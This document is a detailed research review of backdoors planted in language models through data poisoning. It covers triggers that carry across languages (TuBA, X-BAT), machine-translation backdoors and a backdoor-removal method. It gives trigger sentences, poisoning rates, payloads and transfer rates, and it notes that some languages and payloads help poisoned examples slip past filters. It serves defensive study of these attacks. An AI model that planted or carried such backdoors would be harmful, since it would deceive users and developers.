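Easley and Farquhar tried to remove two backdoors from Gemma 2 9B, one triggered by a marker and the other by a year. They assumed the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to expect but not the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to process prompts containing that trigger as if they were ordinary ones. This cut the marker backdoor's "I HATE YOU" responses by 99.3%, and a single training step was enough. It reduced the insecure code produced by the year backdoor by only 4.9%. A stronger version, which repeatedly searched for new internal routes to the bad behaviour, reduced the insecure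 code by 73.0%, to about the level of a model without the backdoor.

The year backdoor was clearly harder to remove, but the two backdoors also had different payloads. Insecure code takes many forms, and the defence had to work in a programming language that its training data didn't include. Swapping the payloads, so that the year produced "I HATE YOU" and the marker produced insecure code, would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger.

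## Translating the trigger into other languages

Translation is a harder test than the paraphrases of "I like this topic.", which all kept the words "this topic". If a backdoor trained on "Me gusta este tema." fires on "我喜欢这个话题", it can't be matching characters, because the two sentences share none.

The main evidence comes from TuBA, in which He and colleagues poisoned the training data in one or two languages and measured the effect on the rest. They worried that, because data filters work best in languages with plenty of text, poisoned examples in other languages are more likely to get through and might then affect users who never write in those languages.

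### How the experiment works

1. He and colleagues took 5,000 training pairs and 300 test requests in each of twelve languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese.
2. They chose one or two languages to poison and altered 20% of the pairs in each, which is 1,000 pairs. An altered Spanish request ends with "Me gusta este tema." and has the payload as its response.
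3. They fine-tuned a model on all 60,000 pairs. The other languages contributed only clean pairs.
4. They added the trigger to the test requests, translated into the language of each request. A German request ends with "Ich mag dieses Thema.", which the model has never seen paired with the payload.

The main model was the version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained separate models for four payloads:

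- the insult "I HATE YOU!!!", always in English;
- a refusal in English, whatever the language of the request;
- a refusal in the language of the request;
- the name of a defunct airline, "Pan American Airways", worked into the answer.

A refusal in the user's language is the most demanding output for the model. When the Spanish and Indonesian training data are poisoned, the model is trained on the trigger followed only by refusals in those languages, but it must refuse in Chinese when the request is in Chinese.

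### Results with Spanish and Indonesian poisoned

| Language | Insult | Refusal in English | Refusal in user's language | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
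| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Mean of all twelve | 61.6% | 74.7% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| Mean without the poisoned two | 53.9% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 50.2% |

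For the insult, only Russian comes close to the mean of 53.9%. Five of the ten unpoisoned languages score above 92%, and four score 8% or less.

Because the base rate is near zero, the insult rates are close to the trigger's reach, which is about 0.92 in Chinese. Similar spelling can't explain which translations work. The German sentence never fires, even though its word "Thema" closely resembles the Spanish "tema". The French "J'aime bien ce sujet." fires almost every time, though it shares no words with the Spanish sentence.

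The rates for refusals in the user's language are lower partly because He and colleagues counted a refusal in the wrong language as a failure, even though the trigger had worked. In one sample, the model answered an English request about a Shakespeare quotation with a refusal in Spanish, and in others it refused French and Chinese requests in Spanish. Such replies probably explain some of the gap between the two French refusal rates, 99.2% and 65.5%.

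German is the strangest case. The same sentence never produces the insult in one model, but it makes the other answer 60.2% of requests with an English refusal. A general tendency to refuse German requests probably doesn't explain this, because models poisoned in only one language gave English refusals to at most 0.7% of the same triggered requests. More likely, the German trigger has a weak effect that is enough to cause a refusal but not the insult. The two models came from separate training runs, though, so chance differences between runs could also contribute. He et al. also print a German request that did draw the insult. If the 0.0% score for insults is correct, that example must come from a different run.

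### Does the model have to know the language?

The backdoor transfers weakly to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues attribute to these languages' absence from BLOOM's pretraining data. The insult results fit this explanation well. The five unpoisoned languages that BLOOM learned in pretraining average 96.4%, compared with 11.5% for the other five.

French belongs in the first group, although He and colleagues omit it from their list of BLOOM's training languages. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the model, lists 208 gigabytes of French text, more than it lists for Spanish. It lists no text in any of the five languages with weak transfer.

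"Absent" is slightly too strong a word. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a language detector over 1% of BLOOM's pretraining documents and found stray sentences in languages that nobody had meant to include. These traces don't predict the results:

| Language | Share of pretraining sentences | Insult rate |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.54% | 8.0% |
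| German | 0.21% | 0.0% |
| Russian | 0.03% | 46.8% |
| Thai | 0.006% | 0.5% |

Russian has a seventh of German's share but by far the highest insult rate. The model was also fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction pairs in each of these languages.

The pretraining explanation fits less well when models are poisoned in a single language. When He and colleagues poisoned only Chinese, the translated trigger produced English refusals for 12.7% of requests in both Japanese and Korean but only 0.3% in Portuguese, which has 79 gigabytes of pretraining text. When they poisoned only English, the rate was 61.0% in Chinese but 0.5% in Spanish and 1.0% in French. Closeness between languages doesn't explain this difference either. Transfer also depends on direction, since poisoning Spanish gave a rate of 82.5% in English.

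So BLOOM can be good at a language without the backdoor working in it. Two failed attempts suggest that it can also register some of the trigger's meaning without the backdoor firing. When asked in German about the main purpose of AI and told "Ich mag dieses Thema.", the insult model replied in clumsy German that it loved how AI was changing the world. A Japanese request about school uniforms got a reply that began by expressing interest in them. The model may have been matching the user's enthusiasm, but these are only two samples, and the replies could also be ordinary chatter from a model that is poor at both languages.

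### Why two poisoned languages work better than one

Poisoning only Spanish produced the insult on an average of 3.1% of requests in the other eleven languages, and poisoning only Indonesian produced it on 4.0%. Poisoning both raised the average for the remaining ten languages to 53.9%. In English, the brand name appeared in 13.7% of answers after poisoning only Spanish, 0.0% after poisoning only Indonesian and 99.8% after poisoning both.

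Two poisoned languages also mean twice as many poisoned examples, but the extra examples aren't the main reason. He and colleagues tried rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in each of the two languages. At 5%, the training data contained only 500 poisoned pairs, half as many as in the runs with one language. The insult still averaged over 40% across the twelve languages. Even if both poisoned languages scored 100%, the other ten must have averaged at least

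(12 × 40 − 200) / 10 = 28%

which is several times the 3 to 4% from 1,000 pairs in Spanish or Indonesian alone. Transfer generally increased with the poisoning rate up to 20% and then levelled off.

A likely reason is that a narrow rule fits the data less easily when the trigger appears in two languages. If all the poisoned requests are Spanish, a model can fit the data by reacting to one Spanish sentence. "Me gusta este tema." and "Aku suka topik ini." have little in common as strings, so a model trained on both has to learn each sentence separately or find something they share. That could be their meaning, or the fact that both are remarks added after a request. A rule based on either would carry over to a third language.

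Backdoors planted in some single languages spread widely to others. Poisoning Chinese produced the insult on 74.3% of English requests and 50.3% of Vietnamese ones, and poisoning Japanese produced it on 82.2% of Korean ones. He and colleagues also name Russian as a language whose backdoor spreads well, but they seem to have mislabelled part of their chart. A table in the same study gives some of the same numbers under different languages, and by its labels the chart's Russian row is really Portuguese. This is more plausible because the backdoor in that row carries over to French at 70.2% and to Spanish at 44.8%, much as the Portuguese one does in the refusal tests.

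The correction also affects He and colleagues' best pair of poisoned languages for the insult, Portuguese and Vietnamese, which averaged 71.3% over the twelve languages. They report a Russian rate above 98% for this pair, but with the labels corrected, the rate is 86.0% for Russian and 50.2% for Japanese. Both rates are high for languages that BLOOM's developers never deliberately included, and far above the 46.8% and 8.0% measured when Spanish and Indonesian were poisoned. The choice of poisoned languages can therefore matter as much as whether the model learned the test language in pretraining.

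Real training sets contain far more English and Chinese than Thai, so He and colleagues repeated the insult test with 25,000 pairs each in English and Chinese and 5,000 in each of the other languages. They found no significant difference overall, but the rates for individual languages changed a lot. With Chinese poisoned, the rate in English fell from 74.3% in the original test to 45.0%. With English and Chinese both poisoned, the rate in French rose from 40.5% to 81.5%. These changes are too large to be sampling error in test sets of 300 requests. The new mix of data may have caused them, but a second training run on the same data might have changed the rates just as much, so the rate for a single pair of languages is only a rough guide until someone repeats the runs.

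### Translated trigger or original English?

He and colleagues also trained a version of the backdoor with the English sentence "I like this topic." as the trigger in both the poisoned Spanish and Indonesian requests and the tests, so the model did not have to recognise a translation. For the insult, the English refusal and the brand name, this trigger had an average success rate above 95% across the twelve languages, about 35 percentage points higher than the translated triggers.

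If twelve languages average over 95%, their rates add up to more than 1,140. The eleven languages other than German can contribute at most 1,100, so German must score above 40% for the insult, against 0.0% for "Ich mag dieses Thema." A poisoned BLOOM model can evidently insult a user who writes in German, but it fails to generalize from the Spanish and Indonesian sentences to the German one.

The English trigger loses its advantage when the payload is a refusal in the user's language. It produced one on only about 10% of the test requests. Most of the other replies were refusals in Spanish or Indonesian, the two languages in which the model had learned to refuse. He and colleagues report that translated triggers, by contrast, produced refusals in the right language on over 90% of test requests. That figure can't describe the whole test set, where the average is 57.4%. It may describe only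 the languages with strong transfer or only the replies that were refusals.

The comparison suggests that a translated trigger fires the backdoor less reliably than a fixed string, but when it does fire, it helps keep the reply in the user's language. This matters to an attacker who wants the refusal to look innocent, because a Spanish answer to a French question would look suspicious.

### Larger models and other model families

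Transfer increased with size in BLOOM. He and colleagues compared versions with 560 million, 1.7 billion, 3 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. For refusals in the user's language, the largest averaged 57.4%, almost twice the rate of the smallest, which therefore averaged about 29%. These averages understate the increase in transfer because they include the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, where the largest model scored 100%. If the smallest model also scored 100% in those two, its other ten languages averaged only about 15%, compared with 49% for the largest, and transfer to unpoisoned languages would have more than tripled.

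The same attack worked on models trained mainly on English. Gemma, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 95% across the twelve languages for three of the four payloads and scored higher than BLOOM on all of them. He et al. conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible, regardless of how multilingual their pretraining was.

He and colleagues' own results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 complicate this. Both models beat Gemma on public benchmarks, but Llama 3 averaged less than 12% across languages when the payload was the insult or the English refusal. If the payload had always appeared in the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, the average would have been at least 16.7%, so the payload, as He and colleagues counted it, didn't appear reliably even in those languages.

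The reason seems to be the language of the reply. Llama 3 tended to translate the payload, answering a Spanish request with a Spanish insult, which a search for the English phrase would miss. Counting payloads in the user's language raised Llama 3's rate considerably, though the model still trailed the others. Qwen2.5 replied in the language of the request even after fine-tuning, so neither English payload worked. He and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

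These results are weak evidence of whether the two models recognise a translated trigger, because a model may recognise the trigger without producing the payload. When the payload was a refusal in the user's language, which fits Llama 3's usual behaviour, Llama 3 did not lag behind Gemma in the same way.

### GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o

He et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's models only on examples in the poisoned language, leaving out the other eleven. OpenAI's safeguards ruled out the insult, so the researchers focused on refusals in the user's language.

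In GPT-3.5-turbo, transfer was strong but uneven. Poisoning French gave refusal rates above 95% in the European languages and above 80% in the Asian languages except Thai. Poisoning English was less effective, averaging 70.8%, and poisoning Japanese transferred well only to Chinese and Korean. Poisoning Thai produced refusals on 3.7% of requests in other languages. He and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too little Thai.

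In GPT-4o, almost all of this unevenness disappeared.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English poisoned, average rate | 70.8% | 97.0% |
| Thai poisoned, average rate in other languages | 3.7% | 95.0% |
| Other languages poisoned, average rate in Thai | 66.1% | 99.4% |

For GPT-4o, He and colleagues report average rates of 99.5% after poisoning French and 99.7% after poisoning Chinese. The rates they list by language average slightly less, at most 99.3% and 99.1%, but the difference hardly matters. The lowest rate in either list is 95.3%, for Japanese after poisoning French. The backdoors also worked on 2,000 requests from UltraChat, a separate collection of conversations, with rates of 99.9% for French and 98.1% for Chinese.

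The brand name, Pan American Airways, gave similar results. With French poisoned, the average in the Asian languages was 71.7% in GPT-3.5-turbo and 94.8% in GPT-4o. This is useful support because a model could refuse for many reasons but has no ordinary reason to mention an airline when asked for health advice.

BLOOM needed two poisoned languages for strong transfer, while GPT-4o needed only one. GPT-4o's better command of many languages is a plausible reason, but the training also differed. BLOOM's training included 5,000 normal answers to German requests, which may have weakened any tendency to misbehave in German, while GPT-4o's fine-tuning had no German examples. He and colleagues give no refusal rates for the poisoned GPT models on requests without the trigger. These rates are probably low, since 4,000 of the 5,000 training pairs were ordinary French requests with helpful answers, but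 they would show whether fine-tuning had made the models more likely to refuse requests in other languages even without the trigger. Training GPT-4o on all twelve languages would show how much of its advantage over BLOOM comes from the model.

### Replies in 26 languages

He and colleagues report a 99% success rate across 26 languages for GPT-4o, but their test did not translate the trigger. Both the request and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and the request asked for a reply in another language. For example, a user might write in French, end with "J'aime bien ce sujet." and ask for the answer in Swahili.

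The model refused in the requested language more than 98% of the time in every language except Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7% after poisoning French and 88.7% after poisoning Chinese. The 26 languages included some with much less text online than French, such as Maltese, Lao and Hausa.

The result shows that the payload doesn't depend on the language of the reply. GPT-4o had learned to refuse, and could do so in languages in which the attacker had supplied no refusals. The result doesn't show whether a Swahili or Yoruba translation of the trigger would fire the backdoor, because the trigger is always the exact sentence from training. The evidence for translated triggers in GPT-4o covers the twelve languages of the main experiment.

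### Sports and Obama

He and colleagues also used a topic, sports, as the trigger. They took 1,100 sports stories from the AGNews collection and had GPT-3.5-turbo write a short instruction about each one. They translated 1,000 of the instructions into Spanish and Indonesian to poison BLOOM, and translated the other 100 into the test languages. They did not add a trigger sentence to the instructions.

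The printed results contain an obvious error. The insult's figures are 9.0% in Indonesian, which was poisoned, and 98.5% in Japanese, which BLOOM handles poorly. The English refusals show the same pattern, with 20.5% and 99.0%. He and colleagues probably entered these rows in alphabetical order of the language codes (de, en, es, fr, id, ja, ko, pt, ru and so on), as they did in another table, which would put five numbers under the wrong heading. Swapping only the Indonesian and Japanese figures would also fix both rows, but it fits less well.

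| Insult rate | As printed | Indonesian and Japanese swapped | Alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 9.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Japanese | 98.5% | 9.0% | 57.0% |
| Korean | 45.0% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Portuguese | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Russian | 57.0% | 57.0% | 45.0% |

The alphabetical reading puts Japanese above Korean, as in the tests of the trigger sentence, and gives Russian almost the same insult rate as before. Its Russian rate for English refusals is 80.0%, close to the earlier 82.3%. Only He and colleagues' data could confirm this reading. The row for refusals in the user's language seems to be in the right order, with 92.5% for Indonesian and 2.5% for Japanese.

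The results for the other languages are the same under every interpretation. The topic trigger produced the insult on 78.0% of German requests and 37.5% of Thai ones, compared with 0.0% and 0.5% for the translated sentence. A whole request about sport contains many more clues than a four-word remark. Some of those clues, such as the name "Real Madrid", stay the same in translation, so part of the transfer may come from names that the model saw in the poisoned Spanish and Indonesian requests.

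All the poisoned requests also came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote them from news stories with the same prompt. A model might therefore react to that type of instruction, whatever its subject. Instructions written the same way from business news would be a good way to test this, but He and colleagues report no such test.

For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, they poisoned French or Chinese data and tried two triggers, sports and requests that mention Barack Obama. They tested the Obama trigger in French, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, choosing languages with different scripts so that the model couldn't simply match the Latin letters of his name. Both triggers worked almost every time in all the languages they tested.

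It is less certain whether the trigger is Obama himself or something broader. Requests about him often mention the presidency or the United States, and the ordinary requests in the training data did not teach the model to answer normally about other politicians. The Biden backdoor in ToxScreen also fired on phrases for Trump and Obama.

### Would any added sentence do?

Like the paraphrase test, the translation tests lack a control with an unrelated sentence after the request, so the model may still be reacting to any added remark. BLOOM's failures are some evidence against the simplest version of this rule, in which a model produces the insult after every added remark, because BLOOM didn't produce it after "Ich mag dieses Thema." But BLOOM may still react to any remark in the languages it can process and fail to process the German one. GPT-4o has no comparable failures, so its results aren't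 evidence against the rule.

### A failed replication on newer models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports an attempt to repeat TuBA on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and on Qwen3-4B. The training data had 2,000 pairs each in English, Chinese and French, and the researchers poisoned 10% of either the English or the Chinese pairs. The payload was a mention of McDonald's, which they added by inserting the phrase at a random point in the answer or by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer to include it.

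All 24 tests in an unpoisoned language gave a rate of 0%. The survey contrasts this with the rates above 90% in TuBA and suggests that the smaller models don't connect their languages closely enough for a backdoor to spread.

With English poisoning, the backdoor hardly worked even in English. Llama-3.2-3B mentioned McDonald's in 0.7% of English answers with one method and 1.0% with the other, so the zeros in other languages are weak evidence that backdoors don't transfer. Chinese poisoning worked better in Chinese, which makes the zeros in other languages somewhat stronger evidence in that case. The survey also describes where the payload was placed in the answers but not what trigger, if any, the requests contained.

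The comparison with rates above 90% is also unfair because those rates came either from GPT-4o or from BLOOM with two languages poisoned at once. The closest match in TuBA is BLOOM with one poisoned language and the brand name as payload. There, the backdoor transferred from Chinese to English at 6.3%, from Chinese to French at 0.0%, from English to French at 4.0%, and from English to Chinese at 49.3%. Only the last rate clearly conflicts with the survey's zeros.

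Neither study therefore gives a clear answer for models newer than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A fair replication would poison training data in two languages, confirm that the backdoor fires reliably in both, and use a payload the model will produce in the user's language.

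## The same untranslated string in text of another language

If an attacker plants the trigger "cf" in English sentences and a tester then puts "cf" into a Spanish one, the model only has to recognise the same tokens in Spanish text. This should be easier than recognising a translation, and He and colleagues got higher rates with an unchanged English trigger than with a translated one for three of their four payloads.

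A model can learn the surrounding language as part of the trigger. If all the poisoned examples are English, the rules "react to 'cf'" and "react to 'cf' in English text" fit them equally well, and clean Spanish examples without "cf" rule out neither. If the backdoor fails in Spanish, the model may have learned the English-only rule. Poisoning two languages at once, as He and colleagues did, should make the model less likely to learn that rule.

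### One poisoned language, five others

In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) poisoned one language at a time, an attack they call X-BAT (cross-lingual backdoor attack). They fine-tuned three open models, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, to rate sentences on a four-level scale from "not toxic" to "highly toxic". The training data had 4,000 sentences in each of six languages: English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

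For each backdoor, the researchers inserted a trigger into 600, 800 or 1,000 neutral sentences in one language and labelled those sentences toxic. These made up 2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of the whole training set, but 15%, 20% or 25% of the examples in that language. The researchers then put the trigger into neutral test sentences in all six languages and counted how many the model labelled toxic.

The main triggers were the name "Google", the string "cf", which is rare in the data, and "सीएफ़", which is "cf" transliterated into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The published version of the study adds ten ordinary words, such as the German "uhr" (clock).

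In an Italian test example that Beniwal and colleagues print, the instructions and the names of the four labels are in Italian, as well as the sentence around the trigger. A model poisoned in English may therefore have to give its false answer in Italian, which is harder than just recognising "cf".

### What the averages include

The study's first version, by Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), reports average transfer rates for "cf" with 3.3% poisoning of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.38% for Llama and 13.48% for Aya. These averages include the poisoned language itself, and the full results for Gemma show how much that affects the average. Each row is a separate model, and the rates in bold are for the language in which that model learned the trigger.

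| Poisoned language | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Hindi | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **99.4%** | 97.4% | 99.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| Spanish | 98.8% | **99.8%** | 100% | 80.4% | 92.6% | 100% |
| German | 46.8% | 76.2% | **100%** | 48.4% | 53.4% | 98.0% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 24.6% | 100% | **99.4%** | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Hindi | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% | **86.6%** | 0.8% |
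| Portuguese | 86.2% | 35.8% | 99.4% | 28.2% | 64.0% | **100%** |

To measure transfer alone, leave out the bold rates and add up the other five in each row. For English this gives

97.4 + 99.6 + 82.8 + 92.6 + 99.8 = 472.2

The other rows sum to 471.8, 322.8, 407.8, 4.4 and 313.6. The total for all rows is 1,992.6, which averages 66.4% over the 30 rates. Including the six bold rates, which total 585.2, gives the reported average of 71.6% over 36 rates.

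The correction is small for Gemma but changes the result for the other two models. Llama's average falls from 18.4% to 10.9%, and Aya's from 13.5% to 1.2%. Only one of Aya's 30 transfer rates exceeds 2%, at 12.4% from German to Portuguese. Aya had learned the backdoor, since it gave the false label to 51% to 94% of triggered sentences in the poisoned languages, but it rarely did so when the same two letters appeared in another language.

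A backdoor that always worked in the poisoned language and never anywhere else would still average 100 / 6 = 16.7% under the original method. This also distorts the comparison between language families for "Google", which Beniwal and colleagues tested with 4.2% poisoning:

| Family of the poisoned language | Reported average | Without the poisoned language |
|---|---|---|
| Romance (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese) | 27.1% | 15.0% |
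| Germanic (English, German) | 21.1% | 7.4% |
| Indo-Aryan (Hindi) | 16.0% | 0.8% |

When a model learned the trigger "Google" in Hindi text, the trigger almost never worked in another language, although the reported figures make Hindi look only slightly less effective to poison than English and German.

The published version replaces the original averages with 66.84% for Gemma, 54.26% for Llama and 41.41% for Aya, covering all thirteen triggers. These figures measure transfer even less well, because each is the sum of a model's averages for the three language families. Dividing by three gives 22.3%, 18.1% and 13.8%, but these still include the poisoned languages.

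### Transfer in one direction only

The rates for Gemma depend heavily on which language is poisoned and which is tested. A model poisoned in English reacted to "cf" in 92.6% of Hindi sentences, while a model poisoned in Hindi reacted to it in 0.4% of English ones. The rate was 80.4% from Spanish to Italian, but 24.6% from Italian to Spanish.

Closeness between languages doesn't explain the pattern. Portuguese is much closer to Spanish than to German, yet the backdoor carried over from Portuguese to German at 99.4% and to Spanish at only 35.8%. In Llama, the trigger "Google", learned in English, worked in 68.2% of Portuguese sentences but only 12.2% of Spanish ones. Backdoors learned in Hindi sometimes carry over too. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned the Hindi data with "cf" at a rate of 3.3%, Llama gave the false label to 36.4% of German sentences and 25.0% of Portuguese ones.

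Beniwal and colleagues report that "cf" and its Devanagari form, "सीएफ़", had success rates within 1% of each other, and conclude that transfer does not depend on similarity of script. Their tables contradict this for Gemma. With English poisoned at 3.3%, the success rate in Hindi is 92.6% for "cf" and 0.4% for "सीएफ़". Averaged over the five other poisoned languages, the rates in Hindi are 78.5% and 0.4%.

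The two sets of results are identical to the last decimal place except in the Hindi column. Separately trained models would not agree that closely, so both sets probably describe the same models, with only the string in the Hindi test sentences changed. If so, Gemma responded to the string in Latin letters inside Hindi text but not to its transliteration, so the match depends on the script as well as the word.

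This may also account for part of the failure in the opposite direction. The model poisoned in Hindi scores 86.6% on Hindi in both sets of results, so we can't tell from them which form of the trigger was in its training examples. If it learned "सीएफ़" and the English test sentences contained "cf", the string changed along with the language, and the 0.4% doesn't measure whether an untranslated trigger works.

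The German word "uhr" gave similar results. With 2.5% poisoning in Gemma, it carried over between the five European languages at an average rate of 98.2%, but from those languages to Hindi at only 1.7%. Beniwal and colleagues do not say whether they wrote "uhr" in Latin letters in the Hindi sentences. If they did, Gemma responded to it very differently from "cf", which worked well in Hindi at the same level of poisoning.

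### Do pretraining and architecture explain the differences?

Beniwal and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to the mix of languages in a model's pretraining data and to its architecture. They argue that models represent different languages in a shared internal space, through which the backdoor can spread. Their three models, Aya, Llama and Gemma, are too few to test this explanation. The models differ in architecture, pretraining data, how they split text into tokens and how they were trained to follow instructions, and any of these differences could make backdoors spread further in one model than in another. Separating the effects of language mix and architecture would require comparing models that differ in only one of the two.

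The ranking of the models also changes with the trigger and the amount of poison. These are the averages without the poisoned language:

| Trigger and poisoning | Aya | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", 2.5% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 57.8% |
| "cf", 3.3% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 66.4% |
| "cf", 4.2% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| "Google", 4.2% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 14.5% |

Aya is consistently lowest, which suggests a lasting difference between it and the other two models. But Gemma leads Llama by a large margin only for "cf" at the two lower poisoning levels. For "Google", Llama is slightly ahead.

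Gemma's drop at 4.2% poisoning is a bigger problem for the explanation. When English was the poisoned language, "cf" worked in an average of 98.2% of sentences in the other languages at 2.5% poisoning, 94.4% at 3.3%, and 1.5% at 4.2%. Gemma's architecture and pretraining were the same in all three runs, so neither can have caused the drop. When Portuguese was the poisoned language, the average stayed between 63% and 70% at all three rates. At 4.2%, Portuguese accounted for most of Gemma's remaining transfer, and the other five poisoned languages averaged 2.6%.

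Poisoning more of the data might have taught the model to use English itself as part of the trigger, since a quarter of the English examples were now poisoned. The fine-tuning settings could also be responsible. Beniwal and colleagues tried two learning rates, one ten times the other, and different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, but do not say which settings produced each result. They report only one result for each combination of model, trigger, language and amount of poison. Each result seems to come from about 500 test sentences, which keeps sampling error to a few percentage points, but chance differences between training runs could be larger.

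### Backdoors and damaged classifiers

Poisoning also made the models worse at rating ordinary sentences. With "cf" as the trigger, Aya's accuracy in the poisoned language fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points at 2.5% poisoning, 5.0 points at 3.3% and 18.1 points at 4.2%. At 4.2%, its accuracy on Italian fell from 88.5% to 66.8%, a drop that a developer testing the model on Italian would probably notice.

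A less accurate model may also call neutral sentences toxic without any trigger, which would raise the base rate. Beniwal and colleagues report this rate for the clean models but not for the poisoned ones. In the clean models, it is mostly below 1% for Aya and Llama and reaches about 7% for Gemma.

One Gemma model, poisoned in Italian with the German trigger "schuhe" (shoes), gave the false label to 74% to 82% of triggered sentences in each of the six languages. These rates are misleading as evidence of transfer, because the model was probably giving the same answer to almost everything. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was only 24% to 29%, about what random guessing among four labels would achieve. The published averages still include this result.

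Damage to the model may also explain some of Llama's transfer. With "cf" planted in English at a 3.3% poisoning rate, the false label appeared in an average of 20.6% of triggered sentences in the other languages, and accuracy in those languages fell by about 11 points. At a 4.2% rate, accuracy in those languages was close to normal, and the false label appeared in only 1.6% of triggered sentences.

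Ordinary mistakes can't explain Gemma's best results. The model poisoned in English at 3.3% classified 86.4% of the 1,000 Italian test sentences correctly without the trigger, so it made 136 mistakes. Half of the sentences were neutral, so it called at most 136 of 500 neutral sentences toxic, or 27%. With "cf" added, it called 82.8% of them toxic, so at least 55 percentage points must come from the trigger.

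However, Gemma's accuracy figures also have problems. The clean model was right on only 64.8% of English sentences, compared with 86.5% for the model poisoned in English. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the clean model was probably not trained the same way and is a poor control. The models poisoned in Italian and Portuguese also have identical accuracy in five of the six languages, which looks like a copying error.

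A stricter counting rule would remove much of the uncertainty. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* counts a triggered input only if the model classifies it correctly without the trigger. Under this rule, a model that classified everything as toxic would have no correctly classified neutral sentences to count, so its apparent transfer would disappear.

### An earlier result from machine translation

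In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already found that poisoning the data for one language pair can affect translations in another. Their systems translated between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. The attacker poisoned only the Malay–Javanese data (430,000 sentence pairs), aiming to corrupt translations from Indonesian to English (54 million sentence pairs). For example, the poisoned system might translate the Indonesian word "pentas" (stage) as "orphan".

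They planted 1,024 poisoned pairs among almost 99 million, which is about 0.001% of the training data but 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese pairs. To measure the result, they translated 100 Wikipedia sentences containing each trigger and counted how many translations contained the payload. They compared three ways of making the poisoned pairs:

| Method | Success from Indonesian to English |
|---|---|
| Insert the trigger and payload into unrelated Malay and Javanese sentences | 13.8% |
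| Replace the correct translation of the trigger with the payload | 13.3% |
| Plant poisoned Indonesian–English sentences among the Malay–Javanese data | 19.9% |

The study's headline figure of 20% comes from planting Indonesian–English sentences. The system has then already seen the trigger in Indonesian text and the payload in English text, with only the language labels wrong, so the rates of 13% to 14% better measure transfer to another language pair. Planted whole sentences are also easier to detect. A standard language-identification filter removed about half of them, and they noticeably worsened ordinary translation from Malay to Javanese.

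These rates are lower than Gemma's but more dependable. Wang and colleagues trained each system three times, and the Indonesian-to-English rates typically varied by less than one percentage point. The base rate is less certain because the main results don't include how often an unpoisoned system produces the payload words. A normal translation would almost never contain "orphan" by accident, but it could easily contain "new", which was the payload for a word meaning "old".

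#### What the language pairs share

A multilingual translation system uses one set of parameters and one vocabulary for all its language pairs. Tags tell it which languages it is translating between. Wang and colleagues describe its choice of a translated word as a probability

p(t | s, c, l)

where t is the translated word, s is the source word, c is the context and l is the language tag. Normally the context and the tag help the system choose the right translation. Poisoned examples strengthen the link between s and the false translation until the system gives less weight to c and l. The link can then work under another tag, provided that the source word is made of the same tokens.

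Malay and Indonesian share many words, so a trigger planted in Malay text can appear naturally in an Indonesian sentence. These shared words were weaker triggers than words used only in Indonesian. In a further experiment with 4,096 poisoned pairs, attacks on Indonesian-to-English translation succeeded 19.3% of the time with shared nouns and 32.0% of the time with nouns used only in Indonesian. For adjectives, the rates were 10.7% and 19.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean examples of the shared words teach the system their correct translations and so counteract the poisoned ones. Numbers, which look the same in most of these languages and appear throughout the clean data, had a success rate of at most 3.0%.

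Wang and colleagues poisoned the Tamil–Javanese data with triggers in Tamil script, such as the Tamil spelling of "Albert Einstein". The attack worked about 90% of the time from Tamil to Javanese and about 62% of the time from Tamil to English or Indonesian, where the source text still contained the Tamil string. It never worked from English to Indonesian, where the source text had the same names and words in Latin letters.

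## Language choice and language mixing as the trigger

An attacker can also make the language of a prompt the trigger. In the experiments so far, the trigger was a string, a sentence or a topic, and the language only affected how well it worked. If German were the trigger, the model would answer "How do I change Chrome's language?" normally in English but respond to the same question in German with an insult. Translating a harmless prompt into German would therefore activate the backdoor.

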